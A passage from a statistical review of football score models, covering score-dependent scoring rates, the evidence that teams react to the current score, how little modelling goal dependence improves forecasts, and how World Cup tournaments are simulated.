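The centre m is closer to the mean but not equal to it. With m = 1.2 and ν = 0.8, for example, the mean is 1.34. The model includes team strengths and links the two scores through correlated random effects, so the dependence can be positive or negative. The dispersion can also differ between teams and between home and away matches.

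Florez and colleagues applied it to Premier League football and Major League Baseball from 2019 to 2022. They report that it fitted as well as or better than Poisson and negative binomial models, and that the pandemic reduced home advantage more in football than in baseball. These results support the model's flexible marginals more than its treatment of dependence.

Other recent work uses the COM-Poisson distribution. Nolan and colleagues cite a 2026 model of football scores by Zhang, Rastelli and Friel, in which the priors can shrink unneeded effects to zero. In *Yellow fever*, Philipson combines COM-Poisson marginals with a copula to model yellow card counts, which are underdispersed.

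In a model that combines COM-Poisson counts with random effects, underdispersion in the counts can cancel the extra variance that the effects add, so strong dependence no longer forces the goals to be overdispersed. But a lower ν and larger random effects both increase the variance, and each match provides only one score, so it would take a great many matches to tell them apart.

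## Scoring rates that respond to the current score

If the home team wins 2-1 with both its goals in the first ten minutes, the visitors spent most of the match behind. If it scores both in the last five minutes, after an early away goal, the visitors led for most of the match. The conditional Poisson model treats these two matches alike. Players can react only to the score at the time, so a model of their reactions needs scoring rates that change during the match.

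Dixon and Robinson (1998), in *A Birth Process Model for Association Football Matches*, proposed such a model. A birth process is a count that goes up by one at random moments, at a rate that may depend on the count so far. In football there are two counts, and each team's rate depends on both. Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian In-Play Prediction Model for Association Football Outcomes*, set out the equations. In slightly different notation, when the score is x-y at time t,

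home rate = a × (home attack) × (away defence) × H(x, y) × s(t) + ξ₁t

away rate = (away attack) × (home defence) × A(x, y) × s(t) + ξ₂t

Time runs from 0 at kick-off to 1 at the end, a is home advantage, and a low defence value means a good defence. The multipliers H and A adjust the scoring rates for the current score. Each has one value for 1-0, one for 0-1, one for all other home leads and one for all other away leads, and equals 1 whenever the teams are level. The factor s(t) raises the rates in the 45th and 90th minutes, because the data record stoppage-time goals in those minutes. The last terms let the rates increase as the match goes on. For a league of 20 teams, the model has 40 team strengths and 13 other parameters.

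Dixon and Robinson used data from over 4,000 matches, with almost 10,400 goal times, played over three seasons in the four English professional divisions. According to Soccermetrics' *Goal scoring probability over the course of a football match*, a review of their paper, both teams' scoring rates generally rose during a match and depended strongly on the current score. Dixon and Robinson found no evidence for the cliché that a team is most vulnerable just after scoring.

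### From rates to a score matrix

At kick-off, 0-0 has probability 1. The program then moves forward in short intervals of length Δ and updates every cell of the matrix:

new P(x, y) = P(x, y) × [1 − (home rate + away rate) × Δ]
+ P(x−1, y) × (home rate at x−1, y) × Δ
+ P(x, y−1) × (away rate at x, y−1) × Δ

The score can be x-y at the end of an interval either because it was already x-y and nobody scored, or because one team was a goal short and scored it. The table of score probabilities after the last interval is the forecast of the final score. The teams score independently within each interval, but a goal changes both teams' scoring rates for the rest of the match, so their final totals are dependent.

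The intervals need to be short. With constant rates of 1.6 and 1.2, the exact probability of 0-0 is 0.061. One-minute steps give 0.058, and ten-second steps give 0.060.

The alternative is to simulate the match. In *Stochastic modelling of football matches*, Maia, Pennanen and colleagues (2023) draw a time for each team's next goal and next red card, keep the earliest event, update the rates and repeat until the match is over. They also simulate stoppage time, which at the end of Brazilian league matches averages about a minute longer if the teams are within a goal of each other.

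### Two kinds of reaction in the worked match

Suppose the rates in the worked match are 1.6 and 1.2 while the score is level. Whenever a team leads, its rate falls by 10% and its opponents' rate rises by the same number of goals. The rates are then 1.44 and 1.36 when the home team leads, and 1.72 and 1.08 when the away team leads.

The combined rate is always 2.8, so the total number of goals is still Poisson, and the reaction changes only who scores them. The probability of exactly two goals is 0.238. A two-goal match ends 1-1 if either team scores first and the other equalises, which has probability

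(1.6/2.8) × (1.36/2.8) + (1.2/2.8) × (1.72/2.8) = 0.541

compared with 0.490 for constant rates. The probability of 1-1 is therefore 0.238 × 0.541 = 0.129.

Both teams may instead take fewer risks when the score is level. In the last column of the table, both scoring rates are 8% lower than usual at level scores and 7% higher otherwise, which keeps the average total at about 2.8 goals.

| | Constant rates | Trailing team scores more | Slower when level |
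|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| 1-0 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| 0-1 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| 1-1 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| 2-0 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| 2-2 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| 3-0 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Home win | 0.467 | 0.448 | 0.450 |
| Draw | 0.247 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Away win | 0.286 | 0.279 | 0.274 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Both reactions add almost the same number of draws, but at different scores. A higher scoring rate for the trailing team cannot affect the probability of 0-0, because neither team trails before the first goal. Slower play at level scores makes a 0-0 draw 25% more likely and a 1-0 result about 6% less likely, which is much closer to the pattern in the Bundesliga.

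The correlation is positive in both cases. Nolan and colleagues suggested that teams protecting a lead might help explain their negative φ. That explanation requires the trailing team's scoring rate to fall when the leading team protects its lead, but most of the evidence suggests that this rate rises or stays about the same.

The starting rates also no longer equal the expected goals. When the trailing team scores more, the home team's average drops from 1.6 to 1.57, because it leads more often than the visitors do, and the visitors' average rises to 1.23. A forecaster who wants particular values of λ and μ has to search for the starting rates that produce them.

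### Leading teams are usually better teams

Estimating these reactions requires separating them from differences in team strength. Suppose that in every match of a league one team scores at a rate of 2 and the other at 0.8, whatever the score. The stronger team scores first with probability 2/2.8 = 0.71. After that goal, the leading team has an average rate of 0.71 × 2 + 0.29 × 0.8 = 1.66, and its opponents have an average rate of 1.14. Going ahead therefore seems to make a team score 45% faster than its opponents, although neither team's scoring rate has changed.

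*Self-affirmation model for football goal distributions* (Bittner, Nußbaumer and colleagues, 2007) models how each goal changes a team's chance of scoring again. In one version, each goal adds a fixed amount to that team's chance of scoring in every later minute. In another, it multiplies the chance by κ, and a third also changes the opponents' chance. The multiplying version fitted best overall. In the Bundesliga, κ was 1.07 for home teams and 1.09 for away teams, so each goal would make a team 7% to 9% more likely to score in each later minute. The home and away estimates were 1.28 and 1.48 in World Cup qualifying, and 1.32 and 1.41 in the German women's league.

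The estimates of κ are largest where the gaps between teams are widest, as one would expect if κ were measuring inequality. Bittner and colleagues used only final scores, which cannot show whether κ reflects this inequality or a response to goals already scored. The adding version of their model leads to the negative binomial distribution when the time steps become very short, but scoring rates that stay constant within each match and vary between matches in a particular way produce the same distribution.

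### Evidence with team strength controlled

*How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?* (2012) tests whether teams react to the score, using goal times from about four decades of the Bundesliga. It estimates team strengths as Heuer and colleagues do, then compares scoring at each scoreline with what those strengths predict. Teams that led 1-0 at half-time outscored their opponents by about 0.15 goals on average in the second half, but strength explains most such advantages. When the home team led by one goal, the balance of scoring matched what the two teams' strengths predicted.

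By contrast, if the visitors went a goal up before about the 35th minute, the home team did better than expected afterwards. In the last five minutes, however, the visitors were more likely to score a second goal than to concede an equaliser. The home team's scoring rate stayed normal and its defence got worse, presumably because it sent more players forward.

The clearest reaction was at level scores. In the last five minutes of goalless matches, the two teams' combined scoring rate was nearly 40% below the average for that stage. After 1995, when a win became worth three points instead of two, the drop was only about 20%. Low-scoring fixtures are more likely to stay goalless, so selection may account for some of this. But scoring also slowed at 3-3, where selection should work the other way, and the change after 1995 suggests that teams respond to the value of a draw. The study attributes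 the extra draws to level scores that persist, not to trailing teams equalising unusually often.

Maia and colleagues found that scoring rates also respond to leads in Brazil. They fitted a model to 3,039 league matches from 2015 to 2022, with terms for team strength, the market value of the starting players, home advantage, the half, goal difference and red cards. A one-goal lead multiplies a team's scoring rate by 0.91 and its opponents' by 1.10, and a two-goal lead multiplies them by 0.82 and 1.21. The model assumes the effect is the same for home and away teams and throughout the match, so it cannot show the late away goals seen in Germany. It also cannot represent slower play when the scores are level.

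Adding the goal difference raised the log-likelihood by 27 for one extra parameter, which is strong evidence of an effect. Each club has one attack and one defence value for the whole period, and only the market values account for changes in its squad. These crude estimates of strength should make leading look more helpful than it is, so the true reaction may be larger than 10%.

Maia and colleagues also forecast 2,611 matches before kick-off, using only earlier results. Their model predicted 26.1% draws without the goal difference and 27.5% with it, compared with an actual 27.4%. The standard error of the actual percentage is about 0.9 points, so the forecast without the goal difference was not clearly wrong. Including the goal difference also lowered the predicted share of home teams that failed to score from 25.8% to 24.0%, closer to the actual 23.3%. This makes sense because teams that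 score faster when behind and slower when ahead have less variable totals than under a Poisson distribution.

Other studies mostly agree. Palomino, Rigotti and Rustichini (2000) analysed 2,885 professional matches with a model that included team skill and home advantage, and found that a losing team becomes relatively more likely to score. Titman, Costain and colleagues (2015) studied two seasons of the top two English divisions in *Joint modelling of goals and bookings in association football matches*. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (Clegg, Song and Cartlidge, 2026) reports that they found home teams score at a lower rate once they lead, and that red cards change scoring rates sharply but yellow cards do not.

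In *A random point process model for the score in sport matches*, Volf (2009) estimated a much larger effect from 40 matches of the 2006 World Cup. Trailing multiplied a team's scoring rate by 2.3 (95% interval 1.1 to 4.8). With only about five matches for each of the main teams, it is hard to separate a team's strength from its reaction to the score, and the estimate is probably too high.

### A false effect in recent data

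Clegg and colleagues re-examined a 2025 model by Leriou and Ntzoufras of the waiting times between Premier League goals, and showed how easily the selection problem can return. The model's shape parameter is above 1 if a goal becomes more likely the longer the wait. Leriou and Ntzoufras estimated it at 0.94 for leading teams, 1.04 for level teams and 1.73 for trailing teams, which looks like a strong reaction to being behind.

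Clegg and colleagues got a similar pattern when they labelled each wait by the score after the goal that ended it. When they used the score during the wait, the three values were 1.18, 1.17 and 1.15. They then simulated matches in which the score had no effect on scoring, and labelling by the score after the goal still gave 0.95, 1.07 and 1.84. The apparent reaction came from the labels, because the goal that ended a wait also determined the wait's group.

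They also compared forecasts at every minute of 280 Premier League matches in 2024–25. Each model below started from the same Betfair prices at kick-off. Betfair's live prices are included for comparison. A lower log loss is better.

| Forecast | Log loss before kick-off | Log loss over all minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson, constant rates | 0.974 | 0.708 |
| Maia and colleagues' model, with shots added | 0.975 | 0.707 |
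| Weibull waiting times, no reaction to the score | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Zou and colleagues' model, with shots added | 0.974 | 0.749 |
| Betfair | 0.976 | 0.683 |

Using goal difference, red cards and shots together barely improved on constant scoring rates. A sample of only 280 matches could be too small to show a slight benefit from letting the rates respond to these factors, but good estimates of the two teams' strengths clearly matter more.

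Zou and colleagues' model did worst during matches. Besides Dixon and Robinson's reactions to the score, it treats goals as evidence about the teams' strength on the day. The revised home strength is

(r + home goals so far) / (r + expected home goals so far) × (original strength)

where r sets how much weight the original estimate gets. Zou and colleagues chose the expected goals by half-time. In the worked match r would be 0.8, so a goalless first half would cut the home team's strength by half. That seems far too much for 45 minutes without a goal. They had also estimated r from the data, at about 3 for home teams and 5 for away teams, but rejected these values because they gave too little weight to the current match. With r = 3, the home team's strength would have fallen by only 21%.

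### When a timed model is worth the trouble

Before kick-off, a forecaster usually needs only the final score matrix, and final scores are easy to obtain for many leagues and decades. Fitting a birth process requires the time of every goal, and preferably of every red card. The process has a dozen more parameters than the independent model and no short formula for the probability of a score. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Maia and colleagues fit a model with 78 parameters in under ten seconds.

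Forecasting a match in progress requires a model of when goals are scored as well as the final totals. If the home team leads the worked match 1-0 at half-time, constant scoring rates give a 0.750 probability of a home win and 0.186 of a draw. If the trailing team's scoring rate rises, as in the earlier example, these become 0.714 and 0.215. Timed models are also needed to estimate the effect of a red card in a given minute, or the chance that a team comes back from behind.

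## How much dependence improves forecasts

When two teams' goals are only weakly dependent, even a perfect model of that dependence improves a score forecast very little. The possible gain depends on how strongly the goals are linked, so a forecaster can work out in advance how many matches it would take to detect that gain.

### The gain from a known correlation

Start from the independent matrix and write the true probability of each score as

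P(i, j) = p(i) × q(j) × [1 + ε(i, j)]

where p and q are the two marginal distributions, and ε is how much more common the score is than independence predicts. If a match ends i-j, the true forecast beats the independent one by log(1 + ε), which is close to ε − ε²/2 when ε is small. The expected gain averages this over the true probabilities, which means weighting it by 1 + ε:

(1 + ε) × (ε − ε²/2) ≈ ε + ε²/2

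The probabilities in each matrix add up to one, so ε averages zero over the independent matrix. The expected gain per match is therefore half the average of ε².

Now spread a correlation r smoothly over the matrix by setting ε = r × a × b, where a and b are the home and away goals measured in standard deviations from their means. The averages of a² and b² are both 1, so the average of ε² is r² and

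expected gain per match ≈ r²/2

No other pattern with the same marginals and correlation has a smaller gain. With r = 0.1 the gain is 0.005, so in a typical match the better forecast gives the actual score about 0.5% more probability. With r = 0.05 the gain is 0.00125.

Single matches vary much more than this. The gain in one match is roughly ε, which has a standard deviation of r. Over n matches the total gain is about nr²/2 with a standard error of r√n, so the gain is r√n/2 standard errors from zero. Setting this equal to 2 gives

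n = 16/r²

That is 1,600 matches for a correlation of 0.1 and 6,400 for 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.1, the forecast that assumes independence would still be ahead about one time in six after a Premier League season of 380 matches.

A correlation of 0.05 is two standard errors from zero after only 1,600 matches, a quarter of the number needed for the log score comparison. If the goals were independent, the forecast with correlation r would score r²/2 worse on average than the one assuming independence. The two forecasts tie on average when the true correlation is r/2, so comparing their scores means distinguishing r from r/2 instead of from zero. This difference is half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many matches.

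These figures hold only if the forecaster knows r. If she uses an estimate that is off by d, the gain falls to r²/2 − d²/2. An estimate from m matches has a variance of about 1/m, so on average the dependence parameter improves forecasts only if m is more than 1/r². This threshold is 100 matches for r = 0.1, 400 for 0.05 and 2,500 for 0.02.

### Dependence with almost no correlation

For the Dixon–Coles adjustment, the correlation is a poor guide to the gain. In the worked match with ρ = −0.1, ε is 0.192 at 0-0, −0.12 at 1-0, −0.16 at 0-1 and 0.1 at 1-1, and zero everywhere else. Half the average of ε² is

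½ × (0.061 × 0.192² + 0.097 × 0.12² + 0.073 × 0.16² + 0.117 × 0.1²) = 0.0033

The correlation here is only 0.008, for which r²/2 would give about a hundredth of the gain. It would take about 2,400 matches like this one for the gain to be two standard errors from zero.

Errors in the expected goals can easily hurt a forecast more than ignoring dependence does. If a forecaster's λ is off by e, the expected loss in log score is about e²/(2λ), and likewise for μ. In the worked match, a 6% error in both λ and μ loses 0.005, as much as ignoring a correlation of 0.1. Heuer and colleagues put the variance of the error in the expected goal difference at 0.12, even with 33 matches per team. If the errors for the two teams are equal and opposite, each has a variance of 0.03, and the loss is 0.03/3.2 + 0.03/2.4 = 0.022 per match, over six times the gain from a ρ of −0.1.

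### Which forecasts change

The next table shows the worked match under independence and three kinds of dependence. The last column uses Nolan and colleagues' mean-based form, which keeps both teams' expected goals fixed.

| | Independent | λ0 = 0.1 | ρ = −0.1 | φ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected home goals | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Expected away goals | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
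| Away team fails to score | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.304 |
| More than 2.5 goals | 0.531 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.543 |
| More than 3.5 goals | 0.308 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.304 |
| Both teams score | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.544 |
| Home win | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Draw | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Away win | 0.286 | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| 0-0 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| 1-1 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.115 |

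Modelling the dependence between the two teams' goals does not improve forecasts of one team's expected goals, the average total or the average goal difference. It also hardly affects the probability that a particular team fails to score. That probability changes only in the model with φ, because that model makes the away goals slightly overdispersed.

The shared component and the conditional model each change the chance of more than 2.5 goals by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. The Dixon–Coles adjustment changes the chances of exactly zero, one and two total goals, but not the chance of more than 2.5 goals or of more than any higher number. It can therefore improve forecasts of whether the total will exceed these thresholds only by changing the estimated team strengths.

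The chance that both teams score is closely tied to the chance of a goalless draw:

P(both score) = 1 − P(X = 0) − P(Y = 0) + P(0-0)

If the marginal distributions stay the same, the probability of a goalless draw and the probability that both teams score rise or fall by exactly the same amount. Each team then fails to score in a fixed number of matches, so if more of these failures coincide, there are more matches in which both teams score. Vaknin (2021), in *Predicting Score Related Events in Soccer*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to forecasting total goals or whether both teams score.

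The probabilities of draws and exact scores change most. Across the models, the probability of a draw ranges from 0.229 to 0.270, and that of 0-0 from 0.050 to 0.072. The models disagree on the sign of the dependence, so a forecaster who picks the wrong sign will do worse than one who assumes independence.

### Why the RPS can miss an improvement

Most comparisons score only the forecast of home win, draw and away win, usually by the RPS. If the true probabilities of a home and an away win differ from the forecast ones by h and a, the expected loss in RPS is

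½ × (h² + a²)

Dependence can change the probabilities of many scores without changing h and a much. With φ = −0.1, a 3-0 home win becomes 18% more likely and a 1-0 win about 6% less likely, but the probability of a home win rises by only 0.005. The RPS does not measure how accurately a model forecasts winning margins.

The RPS is also not very sensitive to the probability of a draw. Moving probability d from a home win to an away win changes the expected RPS by d². Moving the same amount to the draw, half from each side, changes it by only d²/4. The Dixon–Coles adjustment makes this second kind of shift.

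The next table shows how many matches like the one in the worked example it would take for the correct model to beat the independence model by two standard errors, if the correct model's parameters are known.

| | λ0 = 0.1 | ρ = −0.1 | φ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-score gain per match, exact scores | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 0.0090 |
| RPS gain per match | 0.00004 | 0.00014 | 0.00010 |
| Matches needed: log score, exact scores | 3,100 | 2,400 | 900 |
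| Matches needed: log score, results only | 23,000 | 5,500 | 7,700 |
| Matches needed: RPS | 30,000 | 5,800 | 9,800 |

For φ = −0.1, the RPS needs about eleven times as many matches as the log score on exact scores. Switching to the log score helps only a little if the forecast is still just for the result, because most of the information is lost when the exact score is reduced to a win, draw or loss.

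A shared component of 0.1 is particularly hard to detect from results. Detecting it would take about 79 Premier League seasons using the RPS, compared with eight using the log score on exact scores.

### One strength per team or two

Early comparisons of these models often measured how well they fitted past scores. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes a comparison that used AIC and BIC to choose between independent and bivariate Poisson models, and left out the Dixon–Coles model. Ley and colleagues instead compared ten models by their forecasts of 3,300 Premier League matches and 4,268 competitive matches between national teams. They gave recent matches more weight when fitting the models, and for each model they report the rate of decay in weight that gave the best forecasts.

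The table gives the average RPS for the Poisson models and for the best model that uses only wins, draws and losses. The latter is a Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which each team's performance is normally distributed and the match is a draw if the two performances are close.

| | Premier League | National teams |
|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Poisson, one strength per team | 0.1953 | 0.1651 |
| Independent Poisson, one strength per team | 0.1954 | 0.1653 |
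| Bivariate Poisson, attack and defence | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Independent Poisson, attack and defence | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller | 0.1985 | 0.1658 |

Adding the shared component improved the ranked probability score (RPS) by 0.0001 in the Premier League and 0.0002 for national teams when each team had a single strength. It made no visible difference when teams had separate attack and defence strengths. Replacing those separate strengths with a single one improved the independent model's RPS by 0.0007 in the Premier League and 0.0003 for national teams. In the Premier League, using goals instead of only results improved the RPS by 0.0031.

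Ley and colleagues say the bivariate and independent models perform similarly because the covariance, λ0, is near zero. Even a λ0 of 0.1 should improve the RPS by only about 0.00004, so the bivariate model's small advantage may come from rounding or slightly different strength estimates. In preliminary tests, they also let the covariance depend on the home team, the away team or both, but these versions always did worse than the version with a constant covariance.

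### When team strengths change

Koopman and Lit (2015), in *A dynamic bivariate Poisson model for analysing and forecasting match results*, used a bivariate Poisson model in which the teams' hidden attack and defence strengths change randomly from week to week. They tested it by betting on the 2010–11 and 2011–12 Premier League seasons and report a significantly positive return. That return does not show whether the shared component or the changing strengths produced it.

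Their later method is much faster. Koopman and Lit (2017), in *Forecasting football match results in national league competitions*, update each team's strengths after every match by a fixed rule:

new strength = constant + b × (old strength) + a × (surprise)

The surprise is the slope of the log probability of the actual score with respect to that strength. In the independent model, the surprise for the home attack is X − λ, the home goals minus their expected number. With a shared component, it is X − s − λ1, where s is the expected number of shared goals given the score. If the worked match ends 2-2, the independent model gives a surprise of 2 − 1.6 = 0.40. With λ0 = 0.1, the surprise is 2 − 0.21 − 1.5 = 0.29, because part of the home team's score now counts as shared goals. Dependence can therefore affect later forecasts through the ratings as well as the score matrix.

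They forecast almost 15,000 matches in the top leagues of England, Germany, Spain, Italy, France and the Netherlands from 2009–10 to 2015–16, refitting the models after every round. They compared models using the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in RPS by its standard error. Models with changing team strengths forecast significantly better than models with constant strengths in almost every comparison, except in the Dutch league, where the advantage was not clearly significant.

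Estimating all the starting strengths together with the other parameters gave significantly worse forecasts in almost all cases than taking them from a simple fit to the first season. Fitting the model took under ten seconds, compared with about an hour for the earlier kind of model, and the forecasts were at least as good.

The bivariate Poisson model did best overall, ahead of a Skellam model of the goal difference and a model of results alone. This ranking doesn't test dependence, because the bivariate model's result probabilities also follow a Skellam distribution. The main difference is that the bivariate model estimates team strengths from both scores, while the Skellam model uses only the margin and so treats a 1-0 win and a 4-3 win alike. Koopman and Lit do not describe a separate run with independent Poisson goals, and 15,000 matches would probably have been too few for such a comparison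 to detect a λ0 of 0.1 using the RPS.

*Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* includes the independent model. It combines six models of goals with three rules for how team strengths change between half-seasons. The simplest rule, from Owen, assumes that attack and defence change at the same typical rate in every period. The new weighted rule estimates separate rates for attack and defence in each period, so the model can rely less on earlier results after an unusual transfer window. The data run from 2020–21 to 2024–25. The average RPS covers the second half of the last season, about 530 matches in all.

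| | Bundesliga | Premier League | La Liga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson, Owen's rule | 0.234 | 0.207 | 0.201 |
| Independent Poisson, weighted rule | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| Bivariate Poisson, Owen's rule | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| Bivariate Poisson, weighted rule | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| Bivariate Poisson with extra draws, weighted rule | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.200 |

In this table, for Germany and England, the bivariate model made a larger difference than the choice of rule for changing team strengths. All the models performed similarly for Spain. But every rule let strengths change, so the table does not compare changing strengths with constant ones.

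The Bundesliga gap of 0.007 is also far too large to be the direct effect of a plausible shared component. A λ0 of 0.1 should produce a gap of about 0.00004, and a λ0 of 0.3 about ten times that. With the weighted rule, the independent and bivariate models gave the actual result almost the same probability on average, 0.386 and 0.387. But the geometric mean, which falls sharply when a few of the probabilities are very low, was 0.328 for the independent model and 0.336 for the bivariate one. The bivariate model seems to have given very low probabilities to fewer of the actual results, perhaps because its estimated strengths were less extreme. With only 153 Bundesliga matches, chance could also explain much of the gap.

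The version with extra draws has the same kind of shared component, but it did worse than the independent model in Germany and England. If there were strong evidence of a positive link between the two scores, we would not expect the shared component's success to depend so much on whether the model adds extra draws.

### The new Champions League format

*Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* compares the independent model with two models of dependence. All three measure team strength by the difference between the two clubs' Elo ratings at the start of the season. The training data are the 144 league-phase matches played in each competition in 2024–25, and the test data are the 144 played in each in 2025–26. Lower log loss and RPS values indicate better forecasts. The RPS values are about twice the usual size, probably because the calculation omits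 the factor of ½.

| | Champions League log loss | Champions League RPS | Europa League log loss | Europa League RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 0.8988 | 0.3868 | 0.9415 | 0.4089 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.8966 | 0.3865 | 0.9412 | 0.4088 |
| Bivariate Poisson | 0.9074 | 0.3883 | 0.9505 | 0.4085 |

The study concludes that allowing for dependence at low scores is important in the new format. The Dixon–Coles model has the lowest log loss in both competitions, but its lead over independence in the Champions League is only 0.0022, about half the standard error. If ρ is about 0.1 or −0.1, the difference in log loss has a standard deviation of about 0.05 per match, which gives a standard error of about 0.0045 over 144 matches.

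The training data also included too few matches to estimate ρ well, since the standard error was almost as large as the Champions League estimate. When the standard error equals the true effect, the expected gain from including the parameter is zero. Using the clubs' market values instead of Elo ratings gave almost the same estimate (0.109 rather than 0.102), which suggests that the effect does not come from the choice of strength measure. This agreement does not reduce the uncertainty, because both estimates use the same matches.

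The bivariate Poisson model's log loss was about 0.009 higher than the independent model's in both competitions. Its fitted λ0 was presumably above zero, since the two models are identical at zero. A positive λ0 makes draws more likely for the same expected goals, and only 25 of the 144 test matches in each competition were draws. In the Europa League, the bivariate model had the worst log loss of the three models but the best RPS.

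### Larger samples

The other tests also suggest that modelling dependence improves forecasts only slightly. Petretta and colleagues' betting comparisons clearly supported it for only one type of bet. Michels and colleagues found that it added little in women's leagues once team strengths were included. Nolan and colleagues found a larger gain in Premier League data, but it came from models without team strengths. The nested model's advantage at past World Cups was due to a handful of teams.

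The most reliable figures come from very large samples, where the gains were tiny. A Frank copula made almost no difference to van der Wurp and Groll's league forecasts. With Shelopugin and Sirotkin's estimate of ρ, −0.06, it would take about 15,000 matches like the one in the worked example to show a clear gain in the log score for results, and they had about twenty times as many.

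## Dependence in tournament simulations and machine-learning forecasts

A forecast of who will win a World Cup has to cover matches between teams that may never meet. There are too many possible routes to the final to work through one by one, so forecasters simulate the tournament thousands of times and count how often each team wins it. Each simulated match needs a score, and generating one requires an assumption about how the two teams' goals are related.

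### One run of a World Cup

The 2026 tournament had 48 teams in 12 groups of four, and 104 matches. The program first needs λ and μ for each of the 1,128 possible pairings. It then simulates scores for the 72 group matches and works out the tables. Rezaei and Samadi rank teams level on points by their results against each other, then by overall goal difference, goals scored, fair-play record and FIFA ranking.

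The top two teams in each group go through, along with the eight best third-placed teams. Those eight can come from 495 combinations of groups, and the combination determines who plays whom. Third-placed teams from different groups have not played each other, so goal difference is the first tiebreaker between those level on points, and the program therefore needs exact scores.

After the knockout rounds, the program records the champion and starts again. If a team wins 14.5% of 100,000 runs, the estimate of its title chance has a simulation error of about 0.1 percentage points. With 5,000 runs, the error is about 0.5 points.

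Dependence makes little difference to the group tables. If all 72 matches were like the worked match, a Dixon–Coles ρ of −0.1 would add 1.7 draws on average, while the number of draws varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.7.

In the 2018 forecasts by Gilch and Müller, Germany won the title in 26.0% of simulations with independent goals, 26.9% with a shared component and 25.8% with both a shared component and extra draws. Updating the Elo ratings after each simulated match had a larger effect, changing some probabilities by up to 5 percentage points.

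The extra draws could hardly have changed much, because the estimated inflation for the top five teams was between 0 and 0.03. Gilch and Müller nevertheless report that inflation lowered the AIC by about 6 for each of these teams, even for Spain, where the estimate was 0.00. Adding three parameters that do not improve the fit should raise the AIC by 6, so the two columns of their table are probably swapped.

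### Drawing the scores

If the goals are independent, the program simulates the worked match by drawing the home goals from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.6 and the away goals from one with mean 1.2. If they have a shared component with mean 0.1, the program makes three Poisson draws, with means 1.5, 1.1 and 0.1, and adds the third draw to both teams' goals. If the draws are 1, 0 and 1, the score is 2-1.

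The conditional Poisson model draws one team's goals at random, then draws the other team's goals from a distribution that depends on the first number. The Mar-Co model also chooses at random which team's goals to draw first.

To simulate a score from a copula, the program draws two dependent random numbers between 0 and 1, which needs only a short formula for a Frank copula. It then converts each number into goals using that team's cumulative probabilities. In the worked match, the home team scores no goals if its number is below 0.202, and the away team scores two if its number is between 0.663 and 0.879.

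The program can also sample a score from the full score matrix. It lays the cells end to end between 0 and 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the cell in which a random number falls. In the independent matrix, 0-0 runs from 0 to 0.061, 0-1 from there to 0.134, and 0-2 from there to 0.178, so the number 0.15 gives a 0-2 score.

This works for any model that can fill a matrix, and once the matrices exist, sampling a score takes equally long for every model. A program can compute 1,128 matrices once and reuse them in every run. If it updates the ratings after each simulated match, it has to keep rebuilding the matrices, and models that are simple to sample from are then more convenient.

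### Drawn knockout matches

A draw after 90 minutes leads to 30 minutes of extra time, for which Gilch and Müller divide the scoring rates by three. Rennó-Costa (2026) does the same in *Double elimination formats for a 64-team FIFA World Cup*. If the teams are still level after extra time, Rennó-Costa simulates a shoot-out in which every penalty goes in with probability 0.75, so each team is equally likely to win.

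Other forecasters do not simulate extra time. Rezaei and Samadi give each team a 50% chance of winning a drawn match. James Reade, who made the forecast for the Economics Observatory, picks the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the two teams' chances of winning in 90 minutes.

The method of settling a draw matters more than dependence does. In the worked match, the home team goes through 59.0% of the time with an immediate coin flip, 60.1% with extra time and then a coin flip, and 62.0% with Reade's rule. With extra time and then a coin flip, the figure is 60.5% for a shared component of 0.1, 60.3% for ρ = −0.1 and 59.6% for φ = −0.1. Dependence changes how often the match is drawn, but the methods divide most of those extra or missing draws almost equally between the teams.

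Dividing the rates by three also seems to produce too many goals in extra time. In Rennó-Costa's model, two equal teams score an average of 0.75 goals between them in those 30 minutes, and 54% of their extra times end level. Silver Bulletin's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* (2026) gives the historical share of extra times that go to penalties as about 60% in one place and about 70% in another. For equal teams with independent goals, these shares correspond to only 0.6 and 0.4 expected goals in total. Teams that are level late in a match may well play cautiously, as in the Bundesliga, and a model fitted to 90-minute scores does not carry this caution into extra time.

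### Expected goals from a learning algorithm

Many forecasters now use a learning algorithm to predict each team's expected goals, then a simple distribution to turn the two predictions into scores. *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (Groll, Hvattum and colleagues, 2024) turns each past match into two rows of data, one per team. The inputs are eight differences between the teams, including those in market value, FIFA rank and a strength derived from bookmakers' odds.

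Three methods predict the goals in each row: a Poisson regression with a penalty that can drop unhelpful variables, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting). A weighted average of their predictions gives the team's expected goals, and two independent Poisson distributions generate the score.

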